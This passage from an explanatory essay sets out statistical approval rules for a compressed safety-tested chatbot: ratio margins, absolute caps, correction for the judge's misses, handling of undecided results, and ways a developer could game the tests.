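The developer has to register the exact format because "4-bit" is too vague. Kadadekar tested several 4-bit formats. With Q4_K_M, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 percentage points, but the largest change was 57 points with AWQ and 51 points with GPTQ.

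The rule requires one answer per prompt so that everyone counts the same thing. In a disclosure Kaur describes, Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts led to a harmful result. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful result but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

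The prompts come from real conversations because the margin and the cap both concern ordinary use. A cap of 0.2% would mean something quite different on prompts written to trick the chatbot.

The margin comes from the harm formula described earlier. At one injury per 1,000 failures, the original causes about 10 injuries a year, so a regulator willing to tolerate five more a year gets a margin of 1.5. The approval limits the chatbot's use because the same tolerance would give a smaller margin if use grew.

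A ratio can't show whether the original was safe enough, so the rule also has an absolute cap. At 0.2%, the chatbot would cause about 20 injuries a year, and the regulator has to decide whether that is the most the public should accept. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue for separating this decision from the measurement. In their scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and a statistical test then checks whether the system meets that limit. They point out that neither the EU AI Act nor the main US risk framework specifies an acceptable failure probability.

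Failures that the judge misses can cancel out in the ratio, but they make the measured failure rate too low, so the cap needs a correction. The laboratory can hide known failures among the responses to estimate the share that the judge misses. Half of these failures should come from the candidate's answers to harder prompts and half from the current version's, to show whether the judge detects failures equally well in both.

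Comparing each candidate with both the current and the original version guards against two different problems. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a developer who repeatedly updates diagnostic software. In one simulation, each update made one measure of accuracy worse and improved another by half as much. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version led to software that was worse on both measures, an example of biocreep. In another simulation, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing only with the initial version then gave the worst results, similar to those from approving every update.

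If the original fails 0.1% of the time, doubling its failure rate to 0.2% would already reach the cap, so the limit on the ratio to the original has to be below 2 to be useful.

Finally, the candidate must meet all four conditions, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Lee and colleagues recommend declaring in advance how several thresholds combine. The threshold in their own case study is ambiguous. They compared pairs of reviewers on 200 synthetic bids for government contracts. The human-human pair gave inconsistent reviews 3.0% of the time, and the human-AI pair 2.8%. The limit was 5%. The paper defines the limited quantity as the difference between these rates, which is −0.2 points, but later uses 2.8%, the human-AI pair's own rate. Both figures are within the limit, but a 5-point limit on the difference would have allowed the human-AI pair an inconsistency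 rate of up to 8%.

### Running the test

The original fails 130 times in 130,000 responses and the compressed candidate 141 times. The ratio is 1.08, with an interval from about 0.85 to 1.38, so the candidate meets both ratio conditions.

The candidate's own failure rate is 0.108%, with an upper limit of 0.128%. The judge flagged 176 of 200 hidden failures, which suggests it detects at least 83% of failures. Dividing 0.128% by 0.83 gives 0.154%, which is below the cap.

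The positive control fails 255 times. Its ratio to the original is 1.96, with an interval from 1.59 to 2.42, so the test detects it. The candidate passes. If the original causes 10 injuries a year, the results are compatible with the candidate causing between about 1.5 fewer and 3.8 more.

### Changing one input at a time

In each row of this table, one part of the example changes and the candidate no longer passes.

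| Change | Result | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| The margin is 1.3 | Ratio from 0.85 to 1.38 | Ratio to the current version |
| The candidate fails 160 times | Ratio from 0.98 to 1.55 | Ratio to the current version |
| The test is a tenth the size, with 13 and 14 failures | Ratio from 0.51 to 2.29 | Ratio to the current version |
| Both configurations fail 240 times | Candidate's failure rate up to 0.25% | Absolute cap |
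| The positive control fails only 150 times | Control's ratio from 0.91 to 1.46 | Positive control |
| In a later update, the original fails 130 times, the current version 150 and the candidate 165 | Ratio to the original from 1.01 to 1.60 | Ratio to the frozen reference |

If the original has 130 failures, the candidate passes with up to 154. The verdict is undecided from 155 to 241, and at 242 or more the test shows that the candidate is worse than the margin allows. The candidate in the example could therefore leave 13 prompts unanswered and still pass.

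In the fourth row, the current version is no safer than the candidate, so keeping it in service is a poor default. The regulator should require the developer to make the current version safer.

The judge's accuracy could also change the result. If the judge detected less than 64% of failures, the candidate would exceed the cap, although its ratio would still be 1.08.

The method of analysis matters most when a result is close to the margin. The interval from 0.85 to 1.38 does not account for both configurations having answered the same prompts. If both failed on 68 of the prompts, a paired analysis would give an interval from 0.92 to 1.28, and the candidate would pass even with a margin of 1.3. A developer who could choose the method after seeing the results would choose the paired analysis, so the regulator has to specify the method in advance.

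### When failures become too rare for a ratio

At a failure rate of 0.01%, a ratio test with a margin of 1.5 needs about 1.28 million prompts for each configuration. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, people would have to check more than 50,000 false flags across both configurations, which is about 22 weeks' work for one person. This is a sensible point to switch to an absolute test alone.

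The cap would have to be much lower, because at 0.2% a candidate could fail almost 20 times as often as a reference with a rate of 0.01%. A cap of 0.015%, which is 1.5 times the rate at the switch, keeps the standard from suddenly loosening. With 130,000 prompts and a judge that detects 83% of failures, the candidate could have at most eight confirmed failures.

A candidate can pass the absolute test despite a large ratio if both risks are very small. One that fails once in 100,000 conversations would almost always pass, even if its reference fails only once in a million. The ratio is 10, but ten million conversations a year would include 90 more failures, enough to cause about one more injury every 11 years. That may be acceptable for this chatbot, but it would not be if each failure could kill many people.

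The regulator should choose between the two tests using earlier measurements of the reference, before anyone tests the candidate. Otherwise, a developer whose candidate failed the ratio test could argue that failures were rare enough for the absolute test to apply.

An absolute test also has a lower limit on the failure rate it can establish. Even with no failures, 130,000 prompts can't show that the rate is below about one in 35,000. The evidence required also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and at first thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one, Kaur calculates that release would be justified after 915 prompts without a failure when the unsafe system fails 1% of the time, but only after 92,097 when it fails 0.01% of the time.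 By the same formula, 130,000 prompts without a failure are enough only if the unsafe system's rate is above about 0.007%. Below that, Kaur wants developers to name the other evidence they rely on.

### Who bears an undecided result

If the result is undecided and the regulator refuses the candidate, the developer loses the savings from compression, possibly for no good reason. If the regulator approves it, users bear a risk that nobody has ruled out.

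The case for refusal is that the developer controls the size of the test and gains most from approval. If undecided candidates could pass, developers would have less reason to pay for larger tests. Similarly, under the FDA's change plans for AI medical devices, a change that can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

But a permanent refusal would be too harsh. With 130,000 prompts, a candidate exactly as safe as the current version fails to pass about one time in ten. A candidate with a true ratio of 1.2, which the margin allows, fails to pass about half the time.

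Provisional approval would let users benefit while the developer collects more evidence, as the FDA's staged margins did for diabetes drugs. But for a compressed chatbot, this is a slow way to collect evidence. If the developer gave the candidate 5% of ten million conversations a year, collecting another 130,000 would take about three months. The laboratory can run that many saved prompts in days without exposing anyone to the candidate.

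The best response is therefore to test further and keep the current version in service until the candidate passes. Because the second test allows a false-pass rate of only 1.25%, it needs about 151,000 prompts per configuration, instead of 128,000, to give an equally safe candidate a 90% chance of passing. The developer should pay for the test.

The regulator should keep provisional approval for urgent security fixes, with a deadline, a limit on users and a way to switch back.

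### Ways to game the rule

A developer could make the candidate look better by weakening the reference, perhaps by removing a safety instruction from its system prompt. If the reference then failed 200 times instead of 130, the ratio condition would allow the candidate up to 249 failures, but the absolute cap would still limit it to about 186.

Giving the laboratory control of the reference prevents this more directly. The EU's code of practice lets developers go without independent evaluators if they can't secure any after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The model rule has no such exception. To prevent a poor choice of reference, a regulator could adopt the European Medicines Agency's preference for comparing a drug's risks with those of the best available treatment.

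Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. A candidate whose true ratio is exactly 1.5 passes 2.5% of the time, so over 28 independent tests it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. Registration shows how many tests the developer has run, and halving the allowed false-pass rate with each test keeps the total chance of a false pass below 5%, however many tests there are. The result of 130 and 141 failures would pass on the first, second or third attempt, but not on the fourth.

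The count should cover every candidate the developer submits to replace the same current version. Otherwise, the developer could restart the count by making a trivial change. Feng and colleagues likewise limit wrong approvals across a series of submissions. In one version of their method, developers earn more chances by proving that an update is better. Feng and colleagues did not reward approvals alone, because a developer could collect them by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

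A developer could also tune the candidate to the judge, and Ghosh and colleagues list the possibility of building the benchmark's judge into the developer's own system. Suppose the judge detects 84% of failures and the developer uses it to block every response it flags. The chatbot would become safer, but the test would find no failures, even though the 16% that the judge misses would remain. To make such tuning harder, MLCommons keeps secret how it combines its judge models.

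The laboratory can also use a second judge that the developer has never seen. Kadadekar had another model relabel 11,470 items. That model agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them and confirmed all ten combinations of model and format that the study had flagged as dangerous. Two models can still miss the same failures, so people should write some of the hidden failures themselves.

The last trick is to test one configuration and release another. AILuminate's rules forbid developers to advertise results for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from those tested. A developer that adds a new system prompt must clearly present the system as untested. Even accidental violations can lead to a permanent ban.

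A regulator can enforce such a rule by recording a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, and checking that the files in use still match. This is harder when the chatbot runs on another company's model, because the provider may change that model without notice, as Lee and colleagues note. The developer should then obtain a fixed version from the provider or accept that approval ends when the model changes.

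### Routine changes and new capabilities

Ratio rules work well for compression because the original and compressed models do the same job. The same prompts can test both, the original has enough failures to count, and the regulator has already accepted the original's risk.

A new ability removes these advantages. Suppose the compressed chatbot can also order medicines from a pharmacy. The laboratory's 130,000 past conversations contain few requests for orders, because the original couldn't place any. The candidate could order the wrong medicine every time and still have a ratio of 1.08. Adding prompts that request orders would not solve the problem, because the original would have no failures of this kind to use as the ratio's denominator.

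In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose that every company meet minimum standards for dangerous capabilities. To assess misuse, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success causes. They then estimate how much AI adds to the total. A new capability could raise all three numbers, but a test of failures per response would capture only part of the change.

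Their method needs evidence that may not exist. Many of their inputs for cyberattacks are their own illustrative estimates, and they conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they would still make a comparison, looking for a break in the past trend of AI progress.

Developers have an incentive to call every change routine, so the regulator has to define the term. A change could count as routine if it adds no tools, types of input or groups of users, and if the candidate scores no higher than the current version on tests of dangerous capabilities. Any other change would need a full assessment of the candidate's total risk.
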